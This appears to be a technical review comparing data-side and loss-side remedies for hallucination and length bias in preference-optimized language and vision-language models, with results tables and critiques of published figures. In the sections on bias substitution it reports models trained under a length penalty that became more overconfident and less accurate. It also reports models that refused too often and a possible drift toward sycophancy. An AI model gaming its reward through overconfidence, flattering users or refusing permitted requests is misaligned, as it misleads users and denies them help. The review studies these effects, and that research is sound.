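Removing parts of the loss raised the hallucination rate by 1 to 5 points, compared with 11 points for removing the imitation stage. Even these smaller increases may overstate how much the image term improves accuracy. Without it, about one description in six repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and longer descriptions have more chances to include an error.

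### Comparing images and instructions as well as responses

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces EMPO, which compares images and instructions as well as responses. An image generator deletes or replaces objects in each picture, and a language model edits the objects and attributes in each instruction. The model is trained to assign the original response a higher probability with the original image than with the edited one, and likewise for the instruction. EMPO applies the DPO loss to all three kinds of comparison, and gives words for key objects a weight of 0.7 and other words 0.3.

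They trained with both DPO and EMPO on two datasets. The table gives hallucination rates on Object HalBench, where the model's rate before this training was 52.3%.

| Loss and comparisons | POVID data | RLAIF-V data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.9% | 19.1% |
| EMPO | 38.1% | 7.2% |

Switching from POVID to RLAIF-V lowered the hallucination rate by about 30 points with either method, while switching from DPO to EMPO lowered it by 11 or 12. The larger drop from switching datasets could be due to RLAIF-V's on-policy pairs, which compare LLaVA's own answers, or to its size, which is more than four times that of POVID.

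The ablation used RLAIF-V. MMHal-Bench, in the last column, asks 96 questions about images and has GPT-4 grade the answers.

| Version | Object HalBench: hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full EMPO | 7.2% | 25.6% |
| Without image comparisons | 10.8% | 34.4% |
| Without instruction comparisons | 8.5% | 30.9% |
| Without response comparisons | 11.2% | 32.1% |
| Without extra weight on objects | 7.5% | 28.1% |

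The paper's text reports that these removals raised hallucination by 22.9%, 9.5%, 11.9% and 2.6%, but those figures match neither the differences nor the ratios in its results. On Object HalBench, the increases were 3.6, 1.3, 4.0 and 0.3 percentage points, or 51%, 19%, 56% and 4% in relative terms.

The paper also wrongly describes its headline result, an 85.9% reduction on Object HalBench, as a comparison with DPO. That figure matches a comparison with the untreated 13-billion-parameter model. Compared with DPO on the same dataset, the reduction was 63%.

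The weighting is the only purely algorithmic part of EMPO, and its effect on Object HalBench is about one description in 300. The image and instruction comparisons have larger effects, but they add new information, so those effects do not show how much changing the loss would help with the original pairs. Wu and colleagues report neither coverage nor length, but EMPO scored higher than DPO on MMHal-Bench's scale for informative and accurate answers (3.21 against 2.70 out of 6), which is weak evidence that its answers had not become less informative.

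#### Does the DPO formula still hold?

Comparing one response across two images causes a mathematical problem. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that the rescaling factor $Z$ depends on the image as well as the prompt. It cancels out of ordinary DPO but remains when the images differ.

Their alternative, SymMPO, takes two similar images with a good response for each. For each image, it trains the model to prefer that image's response over the other one, so every comparison is again between two responses to the same input. They trained models with DPO, mDPO (which compares images) and SymMPO on data from the same 21,400 images and prompts.

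| Objective | Object HalBench: hallucination rate | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate | AMBER: accuracy on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9% | 49.0% | 71.3% |
| mDPO | 19.9% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| SymMPO | 19.5% | 42.7% | 82.6% |

The corrected formula helped with answering questions, but plain DPO gave the fewest hallucinations in detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect that the automatic captions used to build their preference pairs missed fine details. DPO's descriptions may also have mentioned fewer objects, which this test would not detect.

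They also tested the released OPA-DPO model and found a rate of 6.1% on Object HalBench, where Yang and colleagues had found 13.0%. Results for the same model can differ this much between papers, so comparing figures from separate papers is not a reliable way to rank methods.

### Deleting easy pairs or giving them less weight

The most direct contest between a data-side and an algorithmic remedy comes from Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*. They think that DPO learns too much from easy pairs, in which the rejected response is obviously wrong. Two existing models estimate how easy each pair is, one by how well each response matches the image and the other by how probable it finds each response. Deleting the easiest pairs is a data-side remedy. The algorithmic one, DA-DPO, keeps them all but changes the loss to

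$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(w\,(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big)\big]$$

where $w$ runs from about 1 for the hardest pairs to 2 for the easiest. A larger $w$ does not reduce a pair's influence at first. At the start of training, the easiest pairs push twice as hard as the hardest. Once the reward difference reaches 2, their push is only 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the hardest, so the method makes training on easy pairs stop sooner.

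| Training | Object HalBench: hallucination rate | SEED-Bench: accuracy on general image questions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| DPO, easiest 10% deleted | 39.0% | 50.3% |
| DPO, easiest 25% deleted | 38.3% | 51.1% |
| DPO, easiest 50% deleted | 42.7% | 52.2% |
| DA-DPO | 37.7% or 39.7% | 64.8% |

The paper gives two different figures for DA-DPO on Object HalBench. By either figure, deleting a tenth or a quarter of the pairs reduced hallucination about as much as changing the loss. DA-DPO's clear advantage was in general ability, which deletion harmed, though DA-DPO still scored slightly below the untreated model's 66.1% on SEED-Bench.

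On AMBER, DA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate to 28.0%, from 35.7% with ordinary DPO. Coverage was nearly the same, at 57.4% compared with 58.4%, so shorter descriptions do not explain the gain. Ordinary DPO had already improved on the untreated model, raising coverage from 51.0% and reducing errors per object from 7.8% to 5.5%. The hallucination rate alone would not show this improvement, since it fell only from 36.4% to 35.7% because the model was mentioning more objects.

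The result was less favourable on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a newer model. DPO lowered coverage from 74.8% to 66.5%, and DA-DPO lowered it further, to 64.1%.

### Adding context to the data, then to the loss

In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) started with preference pairs whose prompts include an accurate caption of the image. They compared ordinary DPO without the captions, ordinary DPO with them, and a new loss with them.

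| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B: AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B: Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B: AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 35.5% | 16.1% | 35.5% |
| DPO without captions | 27.4% | 25.5% | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| DPO with captions | 5.9% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| New loss with captions | 4.8% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

On LLaVA, adding captions to the data lowered the two hallucination rates by 21.5 and 10.6 points. The new loss lowered each by another 1.1 points. On Object HalBench, if the test used the standard 300 images, that means about three fewer descriptions with hallucinations. The paper's headline figure, a 36% reduction for Qwen2-VL-2B, is a drop from 2.5% to 1.6%.

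The new loss, C²-DPO, is meant to make the model use the caption. Let $m(x)$ be the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's when the prompt includes the caption, and $m(x')$ the same difference without it. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m(x)\big)-\lambda_c\log\sigma\big(m(x)-m(x')\big)-\lambda_u\log\sigma\big(m(x')\big)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. The second rewards the model for preferring the right response more strongly when it has the caption than when it doesn't. The third keeps the model preferring the right response without the caption, since it could otherwise satisfy the second term by getting worse at prompts without captions. On LLaVA, the Object HalBench rate improved only when both the second and third terms were added. Adding only the second left the rate at 5.9%, and adding only the third raised it to 7.1%.

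The third term could just as well be a change to the data, because adding a second copy of each pair without its caption would have the same effect. But the second term compares two prompts at once, so no set of ordinary pairs can reproduce it.

Ko and colleagues added the same terms to SimPO and R-DPO. The AMBER hallucination rate fell from 17.8% to 14.4% for SimPO and from 38.7% to 29.0% for R-DPO. They don't report coverage or length, but they do report the error rate per object. For SimPO, that rate barely changed, from 2.9% to 3.0%, so the hallucination rate probably fell because the model mentioned fewer objects. The same seems true, to a lesser degree, of DPO on Qwen2-VL-2B, where the per-object rate stayed at 2.7%. For R-DPO, it fell from 2.9% to 2.5%, which suggests a real gain in accuracy.

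The C²-DPO loss helped more when the data was worse. When Ko and colleagues randomly masked captions with a probability of one half, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.0% with ordinary DPO and 8.4% with C²-DPO. Ordinary DPO with intact captions did much better than either, at 2.5%.

### What carries over to text-only models

The advantage of on-policy pairs probably extends to text, because the source of the pairs also mattered more than the change to the loss in Gu and colleagues' text experiments. Imitating corrections first is riskier in text. The evidence for a corrected image description is in the picture, so the model can learn to use the picture more carefully. But a corrected biography may contain facts that the model has never learned, which is probably why reference documents backfired for Gu and colleagues. Corrections that only delete or soften doubtful claims would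 avoid this problem.

Image comparisons and C²-DPO could be adapted to summarization and to questions about a document by removing or altering the source text. When a model must answer a question from memory, there is no source text to change. Ko and colleagues tried their loss on a text-only model by removing the whole question. The length-controlled win rate rose from 24.1% to 25.9%, but it does not measure factual accuracy.

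Automatic labels are the hardest part to transfer to text. An object detector can rank thousands of image descriptions because it only has to recognize a fixed list of objects, but no comparable tool exists for open-ended claims. Coverage is also harder to define for text, since nobody has a complete list of what a good biography should mention. The nearest substitute is counting the supported claims in each answer.

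## Do algorithmic fixes only hide the bias?

Algorithmic fixes leave any bias in the labels for the model to learn, so they may shorten answers without changing the preferences the model has learned. This is true of some of them, especially a fixed penalty on every token, but the same concern applies to several fixes to the data.

Testing it requires a definition. A remedy masks a length bias if answers get shorter and at least one of these things is also true:

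- The learned reward still rises with length, and a penalty merely offsets it.
- The bias returns or reverses when the prompts change or when developers use the reward differently.
- Training pressure moves from length to another flaw, such as unjustified confidence.

Counting words cannot detect any of these. Researchers have to examine how the reward depends on length, try new prompts, or measure other traits of the model's answers.

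### A penalty that offsets the bias

R-DPO, which adds a length term to the DPO loss, is an example of an offset. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at the exact optimum, R-DPO gives the same model as running ordinary DPO and then deducting $\alpha$ per token from the learned reward. The learned reward still includes the preference for length.

How well a fixed length penalty corrects for labellers' preference for length depends on how constant that preference is. Suppose the penalty $\alpha$ is 0.01 points per token, so an answer with 100 tokens of padding loses 1 point for them. If the labels reward each token by 0.01 points, the reward and the penalty cancel. If labellers rewarded length twice as strongly on some kind of question, padding still gains a point there. If they ignored length on another kind, the penalty deducts a point for 100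 extra tokens, whether they are padding or useful detail.

In 11 of the 12 settings where Park and colleagues used a penalty, length still accounted for 19–37% of the variation in the implicit reward on the trained model's own answers, compared with 30–46% without a penalty. This is weak evidence that the penalty only hides the bias, because implicit rewards tend to rise with length anyway. The percentages also don't distinguish a remaining preference for long answers from a new one for short answers.

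### A bias that depends on the prompt

Some remedies correct a reward model's scores after training. A calibration method by Huang and colleagues, for example, fits a curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. But developers use a reward model to compare answers to the same prompt, where the relation between score and length can be quite different.

In an invented example, two answers to a request for an explanation have 300 and 400 tokens and score 6 and 5. Two answers to a simple factual question have 20 and 60 tokens and score 2 and 1. The shorter answer scores higher in both pairs, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.011 per token because the explanations are longer and score higher. Subtracting this trend from the scores widens the gap between the two explanations from 1 point to more than 2. The correction appears to remove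 a preference for long answers, but it actually strengthens an existing preference for short ones.

Lamparth and colleagues found something similar in five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best one. The table gives the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt, before and after calibration. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the calibrated reward model's picks to the original's, adjusted for length.

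| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | School mathematics, before | School mathematics, after | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 | 50.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 | 48.2% |
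| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 | 51.2% |

Calibration cut the average size of the correlation across pooled AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but within individual prompts the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on AlpacaEval and longer ones in mathematics. The effect on quality was mostly small, although accuracy in mathematics fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the Allen AI model.

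An algorithmic remedy can do better on this test. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared a reward model's internal activations on wordy and concise versions of correct answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one, that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from every activation $h$ before the model computed its score:

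$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This method reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.007 in mathematics. The length-controlled win rate rose above 50% for four of the five reward models but fell to 46.2% for Allen AI's. The comparison may favor this method because its developers ran the test and left the rival calibration at its default strength.

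### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Masking is most serious when a remedy for verbosity makes another flaw worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They argue that flaws such as verbosity and unjustified confidence often occur together in training data, and that each partly predicts the labels. If developers stop rewarding one, training can still raise the reward by increasing another.

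They tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In this reinforcement-learning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, here four, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was

$$\tilde R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}$$

where $r$ is the score from Skywork's Llama 8B reward model. With $\lambda = 8$, each additional 100 tokens costs 8 points. Lamparth and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

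They then tested factual accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model generates a free-form answer to each trivia question and an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to check overall ability. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
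| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58%) | 52% (47–57%) | 41% (29–52%) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82%) | 82% (80–83%) | 84% (82–85%) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% (71–74%) | 71% (67–74%) | 65% (62–69%) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62%) | 61% (59–63%) | 62% (60–63%) |

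Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Training without a penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty must have caused the changes at $\lambda = 8$.

The number of questions the model failed to answer correctly rose from about 440 to 590 out of 1,000, while its stated confidence also rose. A user would get shorter answers, but more of them would be false, and the model's stated confidence would be less useful for spotting them.

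#### Why brevity might encourage overconfidence

Expressing doubt with an opening like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds around ten tokens, which lowers the score by about 0.8 points at $\lambda = 8$. Even without the length penalty, the reward model probably gave such answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues added this kind of phrase to correct answers and found that the accuracy of five reward models, including the one in the GRPO experiment, fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

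This explanation fits the rise in confidence better than it fits the loss of accuracy, which was the larger change. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, with 15 points coming from falling accuracy and 4 from rising confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether confidence affected the reward more strongly under the penalty. They also did not count refusals, which may have lowered accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the penalty did harm, but weaker evidence that optimization pressure shifted from length to confidence.

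The strength of the penalty matters too. Training without it added only 12 tokens to the average answer. With $\lambda = 4$, answers were slightly shorter than before training, and neither accuracy nor confidence changed significantly, although four seeds may be too few to detect a small effect. The clear damage came at $\lambda = 8$, which cut answers to 22 tokens below their starting length.

The result also comes from a single small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. Lamparth and colleagues measured true quality by TriviaQA accuracy, so they did not count it as an improvement when the penalty made answers quicker to read.

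#### Other places the pressure could go

Lamparth and colleagues cite one earlier case, in which Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models with a similar penalty. A judge's preference for the models' answers still declined late in training. The remaining fault was that the models were too cautious and refused too often. But Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and did not compare the models' refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty.

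A penalty on length could also make a model more sycophantic, because answers that agree with the user may be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a personal conflict online and whom other users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not. In the GRPO experiment, however, the model abandoned 58%, 65% and 60% of its correct answers when challenged, across the three penalty strengths, with no significant trend.

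### Why scores on fixed responses cannot settle the question

Developers often score a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such score can always distinguish removing a bias from moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting it, even if the score is calculated using the true quality of every response.

The proof uses an example in which each response has three traits: length, a second spurious feature such as confidence, and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the learned reward is the sum of all three. The remedy subtracts length from the learned reward. In the test set, the three traits are uncorrelated and normally distributed with variance 1.

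Developers then use the corrected reward to train a language model. As in the derivation of DPO, the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$. With normally distributed traits, this shifts each trait's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes the average of any other trait $j$ by

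$$\Delta_j = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\, j)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own responses, which the test set does not contain. The table shows four starting models, with $\beta = 1$. Each trait has variance 1, so covariances equal correlations.

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
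|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improved, but another trait changed |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting model. They use the same reward model, remedy and test set, so the test scores are the same in every row.

The table also shows how broadly Lamparth and colleagues define substitution. The third row counts even though confidence falls, because their definition includes any change in another spurious feature, as long as quality does not improve. The increase in confidence in their experiment would require the opposite correlation, with longer answers expressing less confidence, as they would if they contained more hedging.

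Despite the proof, test scores can predict success, though they cannot guarantee it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with how well the resulting models did. The proof also applies only if the test responses differ from what the starting model writes. If they came from that model, developers could reweight them to estimate the effects of training, but this works poorly when training favours responses that the model rarely wrote before.

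#### Measuring the trained model's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues propose training one model with the remedy and one without, then comparing their answers. The comparison should cover true quality and several traits besides the one the remedy targets, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend repeating the comparison with a second starting model from a different family.

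They prove that these measurements are enough to distinguish the outcomes, which follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, it is hard to measure true quality and choose the right traits. MMLU alone would have missed the harm in the GRPO experiment. Even a careful comparison can only rule out substitution among the traits it includes.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to certify success:

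- Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests.
- Twelve reported better answers from the trained model but did not adequately measure other flaws.
- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the remedy's effect on the quality of a trained model's answers.

R-DPO is one of the five. In one setting on Reddit summaries, adding the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues did not consider the drop significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. With 256 summaries per model, the drop is about two and a half standard errors, though the comparison uses only one training run per model.

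The survey shows that evidence is missing on whether most remedies moved the bias elsewhere. Before 2026, few researchers had a reason to check whether a length penalty changed a model's confidence.

### The same charge against better data

The survey also covers remedies that change the data, including balancing, borrowed responses and rewritten pairs. The recommended measurements work for any remedy because they only compare two trained models. The impossibility proof covers only corrections that developers apply to a learned reward, including DPO's implicit reward. Lamparth and colleagues expect the conclusion to hold for changes to the loss or the data, but do not prove it separately.

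Results from several recent reward models suggest that data curation can reverse a length bias instead of removing it. For school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues collected a correct answer (about 171 words), an incorrect answer (about 184 words), and a padded version of the correct answer (about 477 words). A reward model that scores answers by correctness should rank the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

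The older DeBERTa reward model scored the padded version higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, scored the short wrong answer above the correct one more often when the correct one was wordy. It is reasonable for a reward model to penalise padding, but the penalty should not outweigh correctness. If the rewriting introduced mistakes into some padded answers, part of the penalty was justified.

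The relation between length and score in Skywork's Llama 8B reward model depends on the task. The model penalized padding in mathematics, but on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2 its scores still rose with length (rank correlation 0.27), perhaps because the longer responses were better. Lamparth and colleagues used the same model in the GRPO experiment, so they added their penalty to a reward model whose developers had already tried to correct its length bias. They also capped answers at 256 tokens during training. Both facts may help explain why training without a penalty lengthened answers so little.

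Balancing has also given mixed results. Bu and colleagues found that it made answers too short. In earlier experiments by Singhal and colleagues (2024), included in the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, balancing a dataset of Stack Exchange answers lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09, and a judge preferred the resulting model 57% of the time. On another dataset, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the judge preferred the new model 44% of the time.

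Other data fixes target more than length, which leaves fewer flaws for training to exploit. RRM's borrowed responses weaken any feature that does not depend on the prompt, but RRM's accuracy on reasoning problems in RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The ties that Moya and colleagues propose can also vary several features at once, but ties that differ only in length would not reduce a preference for confident wording.

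### When changing the loss removes a cause

The objection that algorithmic fixes only hide the bias depends on the bias coming from the labels. In some models, though, the DPO loss itself appears to add length because it sums log-probability ratios over tokens. Correcting the loss in those cases removes a cause of the bias that better labels would leave in place.

Park and colleagues' results also show that a model can still learn when its response length is limited. Their penalized models moved further from the starting model than models that a large $\beta$ had kept equally brief, and they won more often with GPT-4 as the judge. Training had therefore changed something other than length. But the win rate doesn't establish whether the models had become more helpful or had only gained another trait that GPT-4 scores highly, such as confidence.

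*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) introduces GR³, which changes how the reinforcement-learning method GRPO scales its rewards. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of demanding user requests, standard GRPO doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With GR³, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. During training, answers grew longer, then shrank as performance levelled off. GR³ left answers close to their original length, whereas the strongest penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment made them shorter than they had been originally. The benchmark score does not measure whether the model also became more confident or less accurate.

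The criticism that a fix only hides the bias therefore applies most to fixed token penalties, including R-DPO's, and to calibration curves that combine different prompts. Both offset an average preference for length but leave it in the learned reward. The criticism also applies to balanced data when equal average lengths cause the model to penalize useful detail. ODIN and FiMi-RM are harder to judge. They train a reward model until its score no longer correlates with length, but neither was tested for effects on other flaws in the language model's answers.

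The criticism that algorithmic fixes only hide the bias applies least to SamPO and length-averaged versions of DPO, which correct how the loss adds up tokens. They leave the labels' preference for length in place without hiding it. When Lu and colleagues trained Tulu2-13B with SamPO, its answers still grew longer, so anyone measuring length could see that a bias remained.

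## Do the two kinds of remedy add up?

Better labels or a modified loss may each remove only part of a model's verbosity or hallucination, so developers often change both. A two-by-two experiment tests whether this helps by training a model with neither remedy, with each one alone and with both. In the most complete such experiment on false statements, the combination beat either remedy alone on four of five models, but both remedies relied on the same new factuality labels. The closest experiments on length each omit at least one of the four conditions, and some combinations will probably shorten answers too much.

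### Adding or multiplying

Let $h_0$ be the hallucination rate with neither remedy, $h_d$ the rate with the data-side remedy alone and $h_a$ the rate with the algorithmic remedy alone. There are two natural predictions for the rate with both:

$$\text{adding: } h_d + h_a - h_0 \qquad\qquad \text{multiplying: } \frac{h_d\,h_a}{h_0}$$

The reductions from the two remedies can be added if each removes the same number of errors whether or not the other is present, as it would if they fixed different errors. If each instead removes the same share of whatever errors remain, the fractions of errors they leave should be multiplied.

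The choice between adding and multiplying the effects matters when they are large. If the starting rate is 40% and each remedy alone halves it, adding the reductions gives an expected rate of 0%, while multiplying gives 10%. A measured rate of 5% would therefore look like overlap if we add and synergy if we multiply. Multiplying is usually better for large reductions because it never gives an expected rate below zero.

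### Flipped labels and a factuality margin

Chaduvula and colleagues reported results in all four cells for their method, F-DPO. They started from a public set of preference pairs and had GPT-4o-mini mark each response as factual ($h = 0$) or hallucinated ($h = 1$). They also had a language model write false versions of correct answers. The final dataset has 45,000 pairs.

The data-side part, label flipping, swaps the chosen and rejected responses whenever the chosen one is less factual. After flipping, 20,000 pairs have a factual chosen response and a hallucinated rejected one. In the other 25,000, both responses have the same factuality label, so label flipping keeps the original preference.

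The other part is a margin in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{pairs}}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \beta\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

When both responses have the same label, $\Delta h$ is zero and the objective reduces to ordinary DPO. When only the rejected response is hallucinated, $\Delta h$ is 1, and the factual response has to beat it by a margin of $\beta\lambda$. The experiments used $\lambda = 100$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the required margin is 10, so training keeps giving these pairs almost full weight long after ordinary DPO would have reduced it.

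On prompts held out from training, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models tested, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% on Qwen2-7B. F-DPO left all seven models with lower rates than ordinary DPO did, and six with lower rates than before training. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, whose rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

Five of the models have results for each part alone. The last two columns apply the two prediction rules to those results.

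| Model | Ordinary DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | Both | Adding predicts | Multiplying predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% | −1.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% | 8.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% | 20.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

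On Qwen2.5-14B, flipping alone cut the rate from 8.0% by 4.4 percentage points, and the margin alone cut it by 4.8. The two reductions could not have added in full, because their sum of 9.2 points is more than the original rate. If each remedy had cut the rate by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the result would have been 1.4%. The combination did slightly better, at 0.8%.

That difference is only a few answers. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test prompts. If so, the combination produced 4 hallucinated answers, compared with the 7 expected from multiplying. A separate test of dataset size, which included the same model and method with all the data, gives 1.2%, or 6 answers. This model therefore fits the multiplying rule about as closely as anyone could measure.

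The evidence for synergy comes from the three models in the middle of the table. On Qwen3-8B, the combination gave 42 hallucinated answers, whereas multiplying the remedies' separate effects predicts about 70. Chance would not readily produce a gap that large. The gaps on Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B are in the same direction, but each is less certain on its own.

Gemma-2-9B is the exception. Flipping alone gave a rate of 6.4% and the combination 6.8%, a difference of two answers. The margin alone had almost no effect on this model, so it had little to add to flipping.

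#### How the margin does part of the flipping's work

The margin and the flipping use the same factuality labels, so the experiment compares two ways of using those labels, and a developer without them could use neither method.

The two parts, flipping and the margin, also have overlapping effects. In the published training procedure, $\Delta h$ is −1 for a pair whose chosen response is hallucinated and whose rejected one is factual. Flipping normally removes such pairs. If the version without flipping uses the same formula, the margin changes sign on these pairs and nearly eliminates their effect on training. The table shows the strength of each kind of pair's effect at the start of training, assuming $\beta = 0.1$. Positive numbers favour the factual response.

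| Original pair | Ordinary DPO | Flipping only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual response chosen | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Hallucinated response chosen | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 |

The margin therefore works partly like a filter that deletes mislabelled pairs, which is a data-side remedy. This may be why it did so well without flipping. The effects of flipping and the margin on the initial push add exactly. In the second row, flipping contributes 1 point and the margin 0.5, which takes the push from −0.5 to +1. Their effects on hallucination rates may not add in the same way, because a small change in the model's preferences can change many answers or none.

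A cleaner experiment would combine flipping with a change to the loss that ignores factuality, such as SimPO's constant margin.

#### One model as labeller and judge

GPT-4o-mini labelled the training pairs and also scored the finished models' answers, so F-DPO may partly have trained the models to suit GPT-4o-mini's scoring. On a sample of answers, GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.8). On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. This supports the combined method but doesn't show how much each part contributed.

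The judge's factuality scores also seem to have penalised harmful content. One prompt asked for a playful guide to settling a divorce without lawyers or the authorities noticing. The ordinary DPO model complied, and the judge gave its answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal and unethical behaviour. A score below 5 counts as a hallucination, so some of the improvement may come from models becoming more cautious about harmful requests.

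F-DPO's gains were smaller on the ordinary user requests in AlpacaEval. It still had a lower hallucination rate than standard DPO on six of the seven models, but the rate rose from 2.0% to 3.0% on Qwen3-8B, the model with the largest reduction in the main test.

Experiments on image models also suggest that gains can accumulate. EMPO improved on DPO by almost the same number of points on two datasets of very different quality, so the gains from data and loss nearly added. The combined effect of OPA-DPO's two training stages was close to the product of their separate effects on one benchmark and close to the sum on another. Neither experiment cleanly separates the data from the loss, and C²-DPO has no test of its loss alone because the loss needs the added captions.

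### The same selection under two losses

Selecting pairs and changing the loss are easier to test separately, because selection doesn't require changing the loss. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained two models with DPO and SimPO on a full dataset and on selected parts of it.

The dataset contained 19,579 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with four responses. Lee and colleagues scored every response by its similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. They dropped the third of the prompts whose responses varied most in score, then split the rest in half and kept the half with the higher average score. The remaining third of the prompts therefore had good responses that were close in quality. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval.

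| Training data | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SimPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 18.19% | 17.54% | 6.81% | 5.32% |
| Selected third | 17.73% | 25.24% | 6.65% | 5.79% |
| Random third | 13.47% | 4.90% | 6.82% | 4.77% |

On Llama, compared with ordinary DPO on all the data, selection alone lowered the win rate by half a point, and SimPO alone lowered it by about the same amount. If these effects added up, the combination would score 17.1%, but it scored 25.2%, 7 points above ordinary DPO. On Mistral, the combination scored a point below ordinary DPO.

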